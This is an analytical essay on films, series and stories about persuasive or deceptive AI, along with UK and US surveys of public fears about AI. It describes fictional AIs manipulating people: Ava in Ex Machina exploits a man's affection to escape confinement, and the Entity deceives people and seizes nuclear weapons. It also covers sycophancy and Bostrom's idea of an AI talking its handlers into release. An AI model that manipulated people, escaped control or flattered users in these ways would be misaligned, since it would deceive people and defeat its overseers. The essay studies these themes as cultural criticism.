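In Spike Jonze's *Her*, people willingly trust the AI Samantha, as people do in most of these stories. But Samantha has no goal that depends on their trust, and they resume their ordinary lives after it leaves. The company that sells the system has more to gain from that trust, but the film hardly mentions the company. Jonze said the idea came from a chat program he found in the early 2000s, and that he was mainly interested in relationships. The film won the Academy Award for original screenplay and later became a favourite of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

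In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), a robot called Ava uses a man's affection to escape. Caleb, a young programmer, spends a week at the remote house of his employer, Nathan, who owns a search engine and wants him to judge whether Ava is conscious. Ava flirts with Caleb and, during power cuts that it causes, warns him not to trust Nathan. Nathan eventually reveals that the real test was whether Ava could get Caleb to help it escape. He had chosen Caleb for being kind and lonely, and had designed Ava's face from Caleb's pornography searches. By then Caleb has already reprogrammed the doors to let Ava out. Ava and another robot kill Nathan, and Ava leaves for the city with Caleb still locked in the house.

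Bostrom had suggested that an isolated superintelligence might talk its handlers into letting it out. Garland's *Ex Machina* adds a handler who wants to rescue somebody, and Ava's escape plan would probably have failed with a more selfish man. Garland has said that he was on Ava's side. A viewer who agrees with him will see the story as a prison break, though it is hard to see what Caleb did to deserve what happens to him. The film, made for about $15 million, won the Academy Award for visual effects. Associated Press' *8 Hollywood films where AI is front and centre* (2026), a shorter version of the same critics' selection, includes both *Ex Machina* and *Her*.

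### Customer satisfaction and counterfeit voices

Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof's series *Mrs. Davis* (Peacock, 2023) is a comedy about an algorithm that has already won. People all over the world wear an earpiece and do what Mrs. Davis suggests. It sends them on errands and good deeds, and rewards the best users with virtual wings. A nun called Simone refuses to speak to it, so it talks to her through strangers, who repeat what they hear through their earpieces. It offers to switch itself off if she finds and destroys the Holy Grail.

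Near the end, Simone meets the programmer who wrote Mrs. Davis. It began as a customer-satisfaction app for a chain of chicken-wing restaurants, which turned it down. The wings in the story come from that origin, and so does the quest, because the company's brief had called complete customer satisfaction its Holy Grail. Similarly, CelestAI's users had to become ponies because a client's wording had got into the AI's objective.

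Simone completes the quest and tells Mrs. Davis to shut down, and it does. Because its goal is to satisfy customers, it has some reason to obey one who asks it to stop, though few of the other AIs in these stories would obey such a request. Critics mostly enjoyed the series, but Peacock made only one season. The show's creators used an AI program to write the episode titles, several of which make no sense.

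Unlike Simone's opponent, which keeps its word, the Entity, the villain of the last two *Mission: Impossible* films, seldom tells the truth. In *Dead Reckoning* (2023) it shows a Russian submarine crew an enemy vessel that isn't there, and the torpedo they fire comes back and sinks them. Later it imitates a colleague's voice to send the hero, Ethan Hunt, the wrong way. In *The Final Reckoning* (2025) it fills the internet with falsehoods, gathers a devoted human following and takes over the world's nuclear arsenals one country at a time. Hunt's team traps it in a small storage device.

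The Entity mostly deceives people, and at the end it turns to nuclear coercion. It comes closest to persuasion in its appeal to governments, which takes it little effort. Every government that learns what it can do wants to own it, so Hunt has to fight his own side as well as the machine. He gets around the counterfeit voices by using old equipment and meeting people in person, which would also have defeated Hertling's ELOPe.

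Critics praised *Dead Reckoning*, which President Biden watched at Camp David, more warmly than its sequel. Each film took between $550 million and $600 million, which was disappointing given their high costs. These figures are weak evidence of the public's appetite for AI villains, since *Dead Reckoning* had to compete with *Barbie* and *Oppenheimer*, which opened nine days later.

### *Pluribus*: a planet anxious to please

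*Pluribus*, the Apple TV series that *Breaking Bad* creator Vince Gilligan launched in November 2025, features a virus rather than an AI. Astronomers pick up a radio signal that contains its genetic code. Scientists make the virus, it escapes, and it joins nearly everyone on Earth into a single contented mind. More than 886 million people die during the change. Thirteen people are immune, including Carol Sturka, a bad-tempered romance novelist in Albuquerque, whose wife is among the dead.

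Everybody else, whom the series calls the Others, now wants to make Carol happy. They share the memories of everyone who joined, including her wife. They can't lie. They won't kill an animal or even a plant, so they supplement their food with protein from human corpses. When Carol finds her supermarket empty, they restock it. When she sarcastically asks for a hand grenade, they bring her a live one, and it injures Zosia, her chaperone. Carol asks whether they would give her an atom bomb too, and they say they would. They also tell her that they mean to convert her as soon as they find out how.

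Zosia tries argument first. In an exchange that Rowles (2025) quotes, she asks whether Carol would throw a drowning person a life preserver without waiting for everyone to agree. Carol asks if that means she is drowning, and Zosia replies that Carol just doesn't know it. The argument is clever because it makes Carol's refusal look like a symptom. But it would also justify converting her without asking, and the Others later say they can't do that, because they would need her consent to take stem cells from her body, and she refuses.

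Loneliness affects Carol more than the argument does. She drugs Zosia with a truth serum to find out whether the change can be undone, and Zosia's heart stops. All the Others then leave the city and, in a recorded message, say that they need some space. After more than a month alone, Carol paints a message on the road asking them to come back. Zosia returns and becomes her lover, and the Others rebuild a diner that Carol remembers from her early days as a writer. Carol tells Zosia she knows that they are trying to distract her from finding a cure, but she lets them do it for a while.

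Other immune people respond differently. Koumba Diabaté moves into a Las Vegas penthouse and enjoys himself. Manousos Oviedo, who lives in Paraguay, sets fire to his car rather than accept a lift, because he thinks everything the Others could offer him is stolen. He gets badly hurt in the jungle, and they rescue him anyway. In Peru, a teenager called Kusimayu agrees to join. The villagers chant around her as she breathes in the virus they have prepared. Once she has joined them, they stop chanting, release the animals and leave the village, where they had apparently kept up normal life only for her sake.

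Carol learns of this while travelling the world with Zosia, who also admits that the Others no longer need Carol's body. Carol froze some of her eggs years earlier, and the Others expect to get the stem cells from those eggs within about a month. They have kept to what they said about consent, much as CelestAI kept to the wording of Hanna's shutdown order. At the end of the season, Carol arrives home by helicopter with an atom bomb in a crate.

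*Pluribus* became Apple TV's most watched series, according to the company. The review site Rotten Tomatoes counted 99 per cent of reviews as favourable, though some admirers found the series slow. Rhea Seehorn won her first Emmy for playing Carol (Gay, *Emmys 2026*, 2026), and the series won six in all.

### Why viewers saw a chatbot

Many viewers saw the Others as a portrait of AI. In TechRadar's *I write about AI for a living*, the site's senior editor for AI compared their constant customer-service smile with the cheerful greeting on ChatGPT's home page. He also recalled the hundreds of emails readers sent when ChatGPT went down for a couple of days and they lost a companion they relied on. He wondered how long Carol could hold out before she accepted the hive mind as a friend, a question that later episodes answered.

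Siegler (2025), in *'Pluribus' as AI Allegory*, compared the Others with large language models, the technology behind chatbots, because both have absorbed humanity's knowledge and answer any question at once, blandly and usually correctly. The Others also reminded him of *sycophancy*, an AI system's habit of telling users what pleases them rather than what is true or good for them. In the scene where Carol puts a drug into Zosia's drip, he saw a joke about prompt injection, the trick of slipping a chatbot hidden instructions.

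Looper's *A Writer For Apple TV's Pluribus Has Already Accepted Defeat* picked out smaller moments. Over a drink, Zosia starts explaining, unprompted, where the word "vodka" comes from. After the grenade goes off, one of the Others, who had missed the sarcasm, apologises for getting it wrong.

The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot may flatter people with falsehoods, whereas the Others can't lie. They also tell Carol things about themselves that she would rather not hear. They oblige her in nearly everything but won't answer the one question that matters to her, whether she can undo the Joining.

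Gilligan says he wasn't thinking about AI. He told the games and film site Polygon that the idea was eight or ten years old, and that he had never used ChatGPT and never would. According to Gizmodo's *‘Pluribus’ May Not Be About AI, But Vince Gilligan Hates It Regardless*, he gave *Variety* a similar timeline. He also called AI "the world's most expensive and energy-intensive plagiarism machine", but he wouldn't argue with viewers who saw AI in his series, because he thinks working out the theme is their job.

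The dates support his account of the premise. While working on an earlier series, *Better Call Saul*, he imagined a man whom everyone in the world suddenly adores, and Apple bought the new series in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The dates are less conclusive about the details, since the writers were still finishing the last two scripts in October 2023 and filming ran from February to September 2024. The vodka and the grenade come from an episode by Gordon Smith. Looper reports that Smith told *The Hollywood Reporter* the AI theory was wrong, but conceded that the Others behave like AI in some ways and doubted that the theory would ever go away.

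The series' closing credits also included a line that prompted viewers who read it to think of AI as they began to reflect on what they had seen. The A.V. Club's *Vince Gilligan includes "This show was made by humans" disclaimer* drew attention to the line.

Viewers found plenty of other subjects in the same episodes:

- The Hastings Center's *The Benign Zombies of Pluribus*, by the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno, suspects that Gilligan meant the hive mind of the internet, where one person's suffering is not felt by all.
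- Dyson and Dudas, two political scientists with a podcast, saw the "Amazonification of everything" in the third episode, in which the Others deliver whatever Carol asks for.
- Gizmodo reported a theory that the series is about influencers.
- Michigan Public (2025) carried a review that connected it with the loneliness of the present decade.
- Gerlsbeck Premet (2026), in *The End of the ‘I’*, took its subject to be the collapse of the independent self.

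Audiences can therefore bring a fear of AI to a story whose author had something else in mind. Those who did so most confidently spend much of their time thinking about AI. TechRadar's editor admitted that he was more attuned to AI than most and thought that every review he had read had missed the connection. Siegler said that he was probably projecting. Their accounts don't show how many ordinary viewers made the connection.

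The likeness critics saw between *Pluribus* and chatbots is at least partly real. Gilligan had wondered what it would be like if the whole world wanted to please one miserable person, and technology companies were meanwhile building products that try to please all their users. They arrived at similar manners independently, as Williamson had in 1947 with a humanoid that did Aurora's hair. A critic's comparison of *Pluribus* to a chatbot is therefore evidence of what people had in mind in 2025, but it reveals little about what frightened Gilligan when he thought of the series.

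### An AI that wants people to like it

Gore Verbinski, who directed the first three *Pirates of the Caribbean* films, set out to make a film about AI with *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, which reached American cinemas in February 2026. A scruffy man from the future, played by Sam Rockwell, walks into a Los Angeles diner and says he needs volunteers to save the world. Most customers ignore him until he shows them his explosive vest. He has tried this many times with different volunteers and has always failed.

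A teenager in the suburbs is building an AI, and the team has to get into the house and install controls before the AI becomes self-aware. Otherwise, according to the Austin Chronicle, half of humanity will die and the survivors will be addicted to virtual reality.

Verbinski has explained the villain to several interviewers in nearly the same words. In SlashFilm's *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die Director Gore Verbinski Explains* (2026), he contrasts it with Skynet and HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). He calls his AI "much, much worse" because it wants people to like it and will demand that they do. Its job is to keep them engaged, so it studies what holds their attention and inherits their worst qualities. He told Eulalie Magazine's *Gore Verbinski on ‘Good Luck, Have Fun, Don’t Die’* that he had heard people in the games business talk in the same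 way about keeping players engaged.

Two of the diner's customers have already met milder versions of the persuasive AI, in products designed to be hard to refuse. The Village Voice's *In ‘Good Luck, Have Fun, Don’t Die,’ Misfit Director Gore Verbinski Brings* describes Ingrid, whose boyfriend distrusted technology until she lost him to a new AI product. Susan, whose son died in a school shooting, has had him cloned, and the clone recites advertisements.

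Verbinski thinks the appeal is easy to understand. He asked The Austin Chronicle who wouldn't want their own Radar, the army clerk in the television comedy *M\*A\*S\*H* who has things ready before his colonel asks for them. But he said the AI won't really belong to its user, and asked, "So is it serving you, or are you serving it?" Butler's professor asked the Erewhonians the same question in 1872. Verbinski also found it odd that AI companies had started with music, films and pictures rather than a cure for cancer, which the machine in *Universal Paperclips* did find, though for worse reasons.

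He overstates the contrast with Skynet. An AI that leaves half of humanity dead has something in common with a killing machine, even if it charms the other half. *Demanding* affection is also closer to what Colossus did than to anything CelestAI tried.

The film had generally good reviews but took about $10 million in cinemas against a budget of $20 million. Verbinski told The Village Voice that no studio had wanted to make it, and its small distributor was planning to show it on between 600 and 2,000 screens. Although the film was meant to be about AI and *Pluribus* wasn't, *Pluribus* reached far more people, helped by Apple's marketing and the fact that people could watch it at home.

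### The autumn of the technology villain

By the autumn of 2026, the American press was arguing about a different group of films, in which the villains are the people who own the technology. *Tech CEOs* (Siegler, 2026) lists four. *Artificial* is about the turmoil at OpenAI, *The Social Reckoning* returns to Facebook, and *Musk* is a documentary about Elon Musk. *You Can See Everything*, by Nathan Fielder and Lance Oppenheim, involves Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company Theranos was a fraud.

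Siegler noted that the films were arriving as hostility to technology companies grew, and doubted that this was a coincidence. But he also noted that Hollywood had released similar films together without public hostility to their subject, including two about volcanoes in 1997 and two about asteroids or comets in 1998. Zeitchik (2026), in *How ‘You Can See Everything’ Exacts Hollywood’s Revenge on Big Tech*, saw the films as storytellers' revenge on engineers. Pandey (2026), in *Silicon Valley's horror shows*, found that portrayals of the industry's leaders were growing darker, and The A.V. Club's *Hollywood's finally ready to show the true face of tech villains* (2026) welcomed the change.

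Chow (2026), in *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian*, wrote that the films could damage the industry's plans for AI or "backfire spectacularly against Hollywood itself". Altman, one of the people portrayed, had already said that *Artificial* looked like an awful movie but that he appreciated people's creativity, according to Sottile (2026) in *Hollywood turns on big tech*.

He had seen only the trailer for *Artificial*, which doesn't open until Christmas, so nobody yet knows how audiences will receive it. Most of this debate has been about what it means that the films exist. None of the four depends on a machine with its own goals. They are closer to the scene in "The Perfect Match" where Christian Rinn, the company's founder, pours the tea than to the one where Tilly, its AI assistant, recommends a smoothie.

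### Has the screen villain moved from killer to flatterer?

Verbinski's interviews suggest a tidy history in which killing machines have given way to machines that want to be our friends. His own film is the best evidence for it, because it offers a rare chance to compare two versions of the same story. The draft he read in 2020 dated from 2017, and he told SlashFilm that it had some AI antagonists, but nothing like the final one. Most of his rewriting went into the villain, because AI had become part of ordinary life since that draft was written.

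Other films don't fit this history well. Machines already pampered people in *WALL-E* (2008), and *Her* came out nine years before ChatGPT. Later films still showed AI using force. In *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021), one of the more recent films in the longer Associated Press selection carried by ABC News, a phone assistant leads a robot uprising like the one in *R.U.R.* a century earlier. The Entity was still aiming missiles in *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025). The Associated Press selection also includes *WarGames* (1983), whose military computer is neither cruel nor charming. It can't tell a game from a real nuclear war, and it stops when it learns that nobody can win.

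Some fictional machines are both persuasive and violent. HAL speaks calmly while murdering astronauts. The doll in the horror film *M3GAN* (2022) is a devoted companion to an orphaned girl and kills people who upset the girl. Both its kindness and its violence serve its objective of protecting her. An optimizing AI can use flattery and murder to reach the same goal, so a scriptwriter can include both.

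The press also still thinks of killer AI first. In *Cineplexity*, an American public radio discussion from September 2026, Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026) looked back on the long history of killer AI in film and found that it felt more real than ever. Examples chosen for their persuasive machines can't establish whether persuasive or killer AI is more common on screen, but they do show that screenwriters were using charming machines long before chatbots existed and have continued to use violent ones since.

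Skynet and Colossus had the missiles, and humans had to outwit them. In the two most recent stories, the enemy is helpful and nobody else wants rescuing, so the resistance has to make the threats. In *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, the man trying to save humanity wears explosives to make people listen. In *Pluribus*, Carol has an atom bomb, and Manousos gives all the Others seizures to test a radio frequency, although he knows that earlier seizures killed people.

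## Which fears do the stories express, and does the public share them?

It is easier to see why people would fear Skynet than why they would fear a humanoid that cooks lunch or an operating system that laughs at its owner's jokes, because the last two give people what they want. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal fully developed an idea that also came up at the Royal Society's workshops, that the fears are the reverse of the hopes. For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), they surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what they found into four hopes, each paired with a fear.

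- Immortality and inhumanity: AI might help people live far longer, but they might stop being themselves along the way.
- Ease and obsolescence: AI might free people from work, and then nobody would need them.
- Gratification and alienation: AI might satisfy people's desires so well that they lose interest in each other.
- Dominance and uprising: AI might give people power over their enemies and then turn on its owners.

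Whether a hope about AI or its matching fear comes true depends largely on control. A machine that does all the work is welcome as long as people can tell it to stop. Similarly, an analysis of a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles, presented at the Royal Society's first workshop, found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI.

The machines that persuade people in these stories mostly offer ease or gratification. The passengers in *WALL-E* have ease, but they are obsolete, since the ship would run just as well without them. Quillette's *Robots, Rats, and Hoverchairs* (2023) discusses them alongside Elon Musk's remark to Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, about a future in which "no job is needed". Musk was promising a future much like the one Pixar had warned about.

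Theodore in *Her* has gratification, at least until Samantha leaves. The danger of such gratification is an old theme. In E. T. A. Hoffmann's story "The Sandman" (1816), Nathanael courts the beautiful Olimpia, discovers that she is an automaton, and goes mad. CelestAI's story covers three of the pairs. CelestAI ends death, work and loneliness, but afterwards there are no human beings or jobs, and most of the ponies are ones it made.

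The scheme sorts stories by what the machine offers, so it doesn't distinguish Tilly from Kritzer's search engine, though only Tilly earns money from its advice. It also doesn't identify what a reader objects to when the people in the story are happy, which could be any of at least five things.

### Five readings

"The Machine Stops" best supports the reading that these stories express a fear of dependence and lost skills. Nobody alive can mend the Machine, and Vashti can hardly get through her own door. People still use the story to express this fear. The law professor Daniel Solove finds many of the present problems with AI in it (*A Century Ago, E.M. Forster's "The Machine Stops"*). In November 2023, someone answering a question about the future of AI was "very concerned" that Forster's world was on its way (Imagining the Digital Future, *Will our future resemble the fearful outcome in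 the E.M. Forster essay*).

Both of them quote Kuno's complaint that people built the Machine to do their will but "cannot make it do our will now". He is talking about control as much as skill, and people can lose one without losing the other. In "Cat Pictures Please", the search engine steers a depressed woman towards a better job. She ends up more capable, so a reader who is still uneasy about the steering can't be worrying about lost skills.

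**Commercial manipulation.** The fear here is of a company that uses AI to manipulate people into buying things. The best example is "The Perfect Match", in which Tilly offers people coupons. An UnHerd article similarly links *WALL-E* and "The Machine Stops" to Amazon's delivery drones and a Walmart service that puts groceries in the customer's fridge.

Nobody gets rich in "With Folded Hands," although the glossy booklet and free trial make it look like another example. The humanoids take over people's property and use it to look after the owners. A charity with the same Prime Directive would have done this too, so Underhill would have lost his workshop even without a profit motive.

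**Conformity.** *Pluribus* is the clearest example of this fear, though viewers have also read it in other ways. A virus has joined nearly everyone on Earth into one mind, and they would cure Carol's bad temper, among other things. Forster's air-ship passengers think alike without a virus, and keep assuring each other how advanced they are.

But persuasion doesn't have to make people the same. CelestAI gives each emigrant a world built around what that person values, and requires only that they become ponies. The program in "Sort by Controversial" does its damage by making colleagues disagree, so the fear can't be only about sameness.

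One fear is **losing self-rule, even when satisfied**, and "Friendship Is Optimal" is the best example. If everyone had been sober and fully informed when they agreed to upload, CelestAI would still be permanently in charge. This fear explains the unease that remains once the deception and misery are removed.

In "The Evitable Conflict", however, Susan Calvin is content to let the Machines control humanity's future because she thinks people never controlled it anyway. The same plot can therefore frighten or reassure readers, depending on how free they think people were to begin with.

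Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) suggests instead that a machine that knows a lot doesn't scare us, but "a machine that wants something does". That fits the paperclip machine and CelestAI, but not Forster's Machine, whose people have handed their lives over to it even though it wants nothing. The fear of losing self-rule fits both kinds of story, which counts in favour of that explanation.

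**The gullibility of other people.** In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this fear the *third-person effect*, the tendency of people to think that others are more easily influenced than they are. In one of his examples, from the Second World War, Japanese aircraft dropped leaflets on a unit of black American soldiers on Iwo Jima, telling them not to risk their lives in a white man's war. The unit's white officers responded by pulling it back the next day, though Davison found no sign that the leaflets had swayed the soldiers.

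Underhill behaves rather like those officers. When he opens the humanoids' booklet, he sees at once that *women* will find it irresistible. Lars, in "Friendship Is Optimal", is sure that ordinary people will never upload, and he ends up as a pony himself. Iceman seems to have noticed the effect and used it as a trap. *Metal Gear Solid 2* works against this reading more directly, because the player has been taking orders from a machine for hours and can't look down on someone else for doing so.

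Most of the stories support more than one of these readings, and a reader may hold several at once. Readers can also take the stories too literally. Heffernan (2023) argues in *Orga is not Mecha* that literal readings of fiction are doing damage in the real world. A fictional machine may stand for something that isn't a machine, as the humanoids partly stood for Williamson's mother.

### What Britons made of the perfect friend

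Cave and Dihal then worked with Kate Coughlan of the BBC to survey the public about the eight hopes and fears they had identified. The results were published in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. The market research firm GfK surveyed 1,078 people online, weighted to represent the United Kingdom. Those who had heard of AI read one sentence for each hope and each fear, in random order and without being told which were hopes and which were fears.

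Respondents rated each sentence from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and then rated how likely it was to come true. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal counted scores of 1 to 3 on the first rating as concern and 8 to 10 as excitement. They counted scores of 8 to 10 on the second as "likely".

| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
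| Make daily life easier (ease) | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Make us over-reliant and replace people (obsolescence) | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Become the perfect friend (gratification) | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Suit us so well that we prefer it to people (alienation) | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Strengthen our military (dominance) | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Let computers become more powerful than us (uprising) | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
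| Let us live forever (immortality) | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Make us more machine than human (inhumanity) | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

Surprisingly, nearly three times as many people were concerned as excited by the perfect friend, which the researchers had written as a hope. Their sentence described a friend who would always listen and was "ready to meet our every desire". People seem to have imagined for themselves how such a friend could turn out badly.

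Obsolescence and alienation, the two fears closest to the persuasion stories, each worried 51 per cent of respondents, while 45 per cent worried about computers becoming more powerful than people. But only 18 per cent thought alienation was likely, compared with 30 per cent for more powerful computers. Fewer than half as many respondents had heard of alienation as had heard of computers becoming more powerful.

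Cave and colleagues admit that their wording muddled two of the fears. The sentence for obsolescence mentioned jobs, relationships and socialising, so someone who dreaded loneliness and someone who dreaded losing their job would have given it the same score. The sentence for uprising has a similar problem. It described AI becoming more powerful than us but didn't mention a revolt, so it also fits CelestAI, which gains that power without breaking a rule.

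Earlier in the survey, 622 people answered a request to describe AI to a friend in their own words. A quarter of them mentioned robots. Nearly 8 per cent expressed anxiety, although they had been asked for a description. One felt "we might lose control of our lives if AI takes over". Only 14 people mentioned fiction, and the film they named most often was *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, about a robot boy who wants his mother to love him.

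About 62 per cent of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. "Who is going to ask me?" one of them wrote. Others blamed companies, scientists or politicians who never listen. This is a fear of losing self-rule, but these respondents thought they had already lost it to other people. Of the stories, "The Perfect Match" comes closest to this view.

### The surveys of 2025 and 2026

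Job loss is the best-documented worry in recent polls. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked US adults whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference over the next 20 years. Seventy-one per cent expected fewer, up from 64 per cent two years earlier, and only 5 per cent expected more. In Britain, researchers at King's College London surveyed more than 4,500 people. Desmarais (2026) reported in *Mass unemployment, civil unrest* that seven in ten were worried about the economic effects of job losses and one in five expected civil unrest.

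This fear of obsolescence is at least as old as the humanoids. In the 1940s, newspapers predicted that the first electronic computers would make many essential workers redundant and leave the rest as "moronic button-pushers, lever-pullers, and dial-watchers" (Oxford University Press, 2018). The hopeful view also persists. According to *Work in the Future* (2026), an essay on human obsolescence in fiction and reality, Sam Altman calls the coming of AI a renaissance, while artists who watch programs produce text and pictures feel their living is threatened.

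However, AI could cause job losses without persuading anyone. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, published in September 2025, is more relevant to the persuasion stories. It reports that 53 per cent of American adults said AI would worsen people's ability to think creatively, while 16 per cent said it would improve it. About half thought AI would worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships.

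Of the five readings, dependence and lost skills has the clearest support, followed closely by the fear of alienation. The answers don't show that alienation has gone from a remote prospect in 2019 to something half the public expects, because the questions differed. The British were asked about *preferring* machines, and the Americans about relationships getting worse, which is much easier to agree to.

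Americans have also become more worried about AI in general. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, report that half of US adults in June 2025 felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent when Pew asked in 2021. In 2025, only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 38 per cent felt both equally.

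Meanwhile, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults that February, found that Americans were using chatbots more than ever. Aurora Underhill would recognise this combination of worry and use, although the people who worry and the people who use chatbots needn't be the same.

The evidence on manipulation and misinformation is thinner. Americans told the Pew Research Center in 2025 that it was important to be able to tell whether a person or an AI had made a picture, video or text, but many didn't trust their own ability to do it. That counts somewhat against the third-person effect, since people who thought only others were gullible would have been more confident.

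It doesn't rule the effect out, because Pew's questions about creativity and relationships asked what AI would do to *people*, and respondents could easily have had others in mind. A proper test would ask each respondent one question about themselves and another about most people. Suppose 700 out of 1,000 typical citizens said that a chatbot could fool most people more easily than it could fool them. At least 200 of the 700 must be wrong, because no more than half of any group can be harder to fool than most of its members.

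Recent evidence would be most useful on the fear of extinction, since several of the stories end with it. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reported a British Science Association survey in which 36 per cent of the public thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, but that was ten years ago, when hardly anyone had talked to a capable chatbot. In the same survey, 60 per cent expected fewer jobs within a decade, and 46 per cent opposed giving robots or AI a personality, which is much of Samantha's appeal as a product.

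None of these questions is about a company steering its customers or a public coming to think alike, so the figures are not evidence for or against the commercial reading or the fear of conformity.

### Why self-rule is hard to ask about

Polls can ask people whether they expect fewer jobs, but it is much harder to ask whether they would mind losing control of their lives to something that made them happy, because the answer depends on what they count as control and happiness. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found a similar difference among experts. The study used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, many of them scientists and technologists, and to label each premise as a fact, a forecast, a cause, a definition or a value.

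When guests disagreed about whether AI would wipe out humanity or destroy jobs, they mostly disagreed about what would happen and why. Their disagreements about AI and human relationships depended far more on values and definitions. In one comparison, Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the AI companion company Replika, said that her product made people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doubted whether relief from an artificial partner was the benefit she claimed to be measuring, though he didn't dispute her measurements.

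Koçak and colleagues also paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one on the same topic and checked whether one person could hold both. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of the pairs about extinction, but in only 26 per cent of those about relationships. For example, someone can believe that Samantha was good for Theodore during his divorce and also that a country full of people like him would be a sad place.

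This makes Pew's figure on relationships harder to interpret. Two people who both expect their neighbours to spend every evening talking to chatbots could give opposite answers, because only one of them thinks such friendships are meaningful. The question also can't identify respondents who think that people will be content but object anyway, and theirs is the fear that "Friendship Is Optimal" expresses best.

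### Screen stories and experts' worries

A survey of the stories might show whether they focus on the same things as the public. Christopher Noessel, a designer then at IBM, attempted one in *Untold AI* (2018), a series of posts on his blog about technology in science fiction. He started with a workshop of eight people in Norway, added titles from Wikipedia and IMDb, and ended up with about 120 films and programmes, from *Metropolis* (1927) to 2017 releases.

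For each one, he asked what an audience might reasonably conclude about real AI. He called these conclusions takeaways and ranked the 35 he found by how often they came up. These are the takeaways relevant to persuasive machines, with two about violence for comparison.

| Rank out of 35 | Takeaway |
|---|---|
| 1 | AI will be a useful servant |
| 3 | AI will try to subjugate us |
| 4 | AI will deceive us |
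| 14 | AI will try to eliminate humans |
| 19 | AI will diminish us, because we rely on it too much |
| 23 | AI will pursue its goal in ways most people find unreasonable |
| 31 | A superintelligent AI will influence us through money |

The list includes every element of the persuasion plot, but all except the useful servant and the deceiver rank well down. The deceiver matches only partly, because *Untold AI* defines deception as passing as human, faking pictures and recordings, or convincing people that a machine is really a person. The Entity does some of this, but CelestAI would hardly count, because it makes most of its converts by telling them the truth.

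Noessel also averaged the critics' scores for the titles behind each takeaway. Those about AI that diminishes its users averaged 95 per cent, and those about AI that tries to eliminate humans averaged 55 per cent. Critics seem to rate stories about dependence more highly than stories about extermination, but Noessel gave every episode of the series *Black Mirror* the same high score, which could raise an average based on only a few titles.

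He then compared the takeaways with recommendations published by groups that think about the future of AI. Screen stories touched on 22 of the recommendations and missed 27. (A later version has 29 missing, after he added Google's AI principles and a document he helped write.) The missing recommendations included that AI should be able to explain its reasoning and should show how confident it is, and that anyone subject to its decisions should be able to appeal to a human. *Untold AI* suggests that careful engineering is dull to watch.

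The experts wanted governments to manage labour markets that AI had upended, but Noessel found no film or programme about this. This gap stands out beside the polls because job losses are the public's best-documented fear. The gap is only in stories about dealing with the problem, since *WALL-E*, which is on his list, shows what life is like when nobody has a job.

Conversely, twelve takeaways from the stories had no counterpart in the experts' documents. They include the AI that is evil for no reason and the one that comes alive when somebody spills champagne on its keyboard. In *Untold AI video*, Noessel adds that about 74 per cent of the AIs on screen are robots, while the experts worry about an AI's goals rather than its body. He also rejects the idea that AI could never control people, arguing that we control tigers, which are stronger than we are, because we are cleverer.

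He acknowledges the weaknesses of his method, which he calls more of a craft than a science. He did the tagging himself. A long television series counted as much as one film, while a franchise with many films, such as *The Terminator*, counted many times. His ranking is a fair guide to what had been on screen by 2017, but the exact positions don't deserve much weight.

### Whose fears are they?

The people who write stories about AI are not representative of the public. The anthropologist Beth Singler, in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, points out that most of these stories are "written for and by young, white men". Writers choose ideas they think will work as stories, and a magazine editor or a studio then chooses among the stories. Verbinski's film and *Pluribus* might show a good deal about what Verbinski and Gilligan dislike without showing how many people agree with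 them.

Polls have a different weakness, which is that people may express concerns they considered only because they were asked. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning, asked people to rate 16 separate concerns about AI, and then asked whether reading about so many of them had changed how concerned they were. In the British survey, only 12 per cent mentioned any hope or fear when they described AI in their own words, but half were concerned about alienation when asked about it. The first question wasn't about feelings, so the gap exaggerates the effect of prompting, but it is still a reason not to treat 51 per cent as the share of people who worry about alienation without being asked.

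The word "AI" is also a problem because it covers many different things. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) notes that research usually treats AI as a single thing, although people may feel quite differently about different uses. It also finds that some uses raise particular concerns among people on lower incomes, people from minority ethnic backgrounds and people with fewer digital skills. A national average would hide these differences. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) notes that on social media alone, "AI" can mean the program that picks the posts, a fake user who writes them, or a topic of conversation.

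The meaning of "AI" has also shifted over time. According to NatCen's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), people have dealt with AI directly only since ChatGPT arrived at the end of 2022. Pew's figures of 37 per cent in 2021 and 50 per cent in 2025 come from the same question, but respondents in 2021 were probably thinking of AI in a film or a warehouse, and those in 2025 of AI on their phones.

Most of the evidence also comes from a small part of the world. Of the 120 titles in *Untold AI*, American companies made or co-produced 103. India, which makes far more films than the United States, had four, and Nigeria, the second-largest producer, had none. Noessel concluded that those countries were less interested in the subject, but he acknowledged that his databases favour English. Cave and Dihal drew their four pairs from Western stories in English. The polls on jobs come from the United States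 and Britain, where people watch many of the same films.

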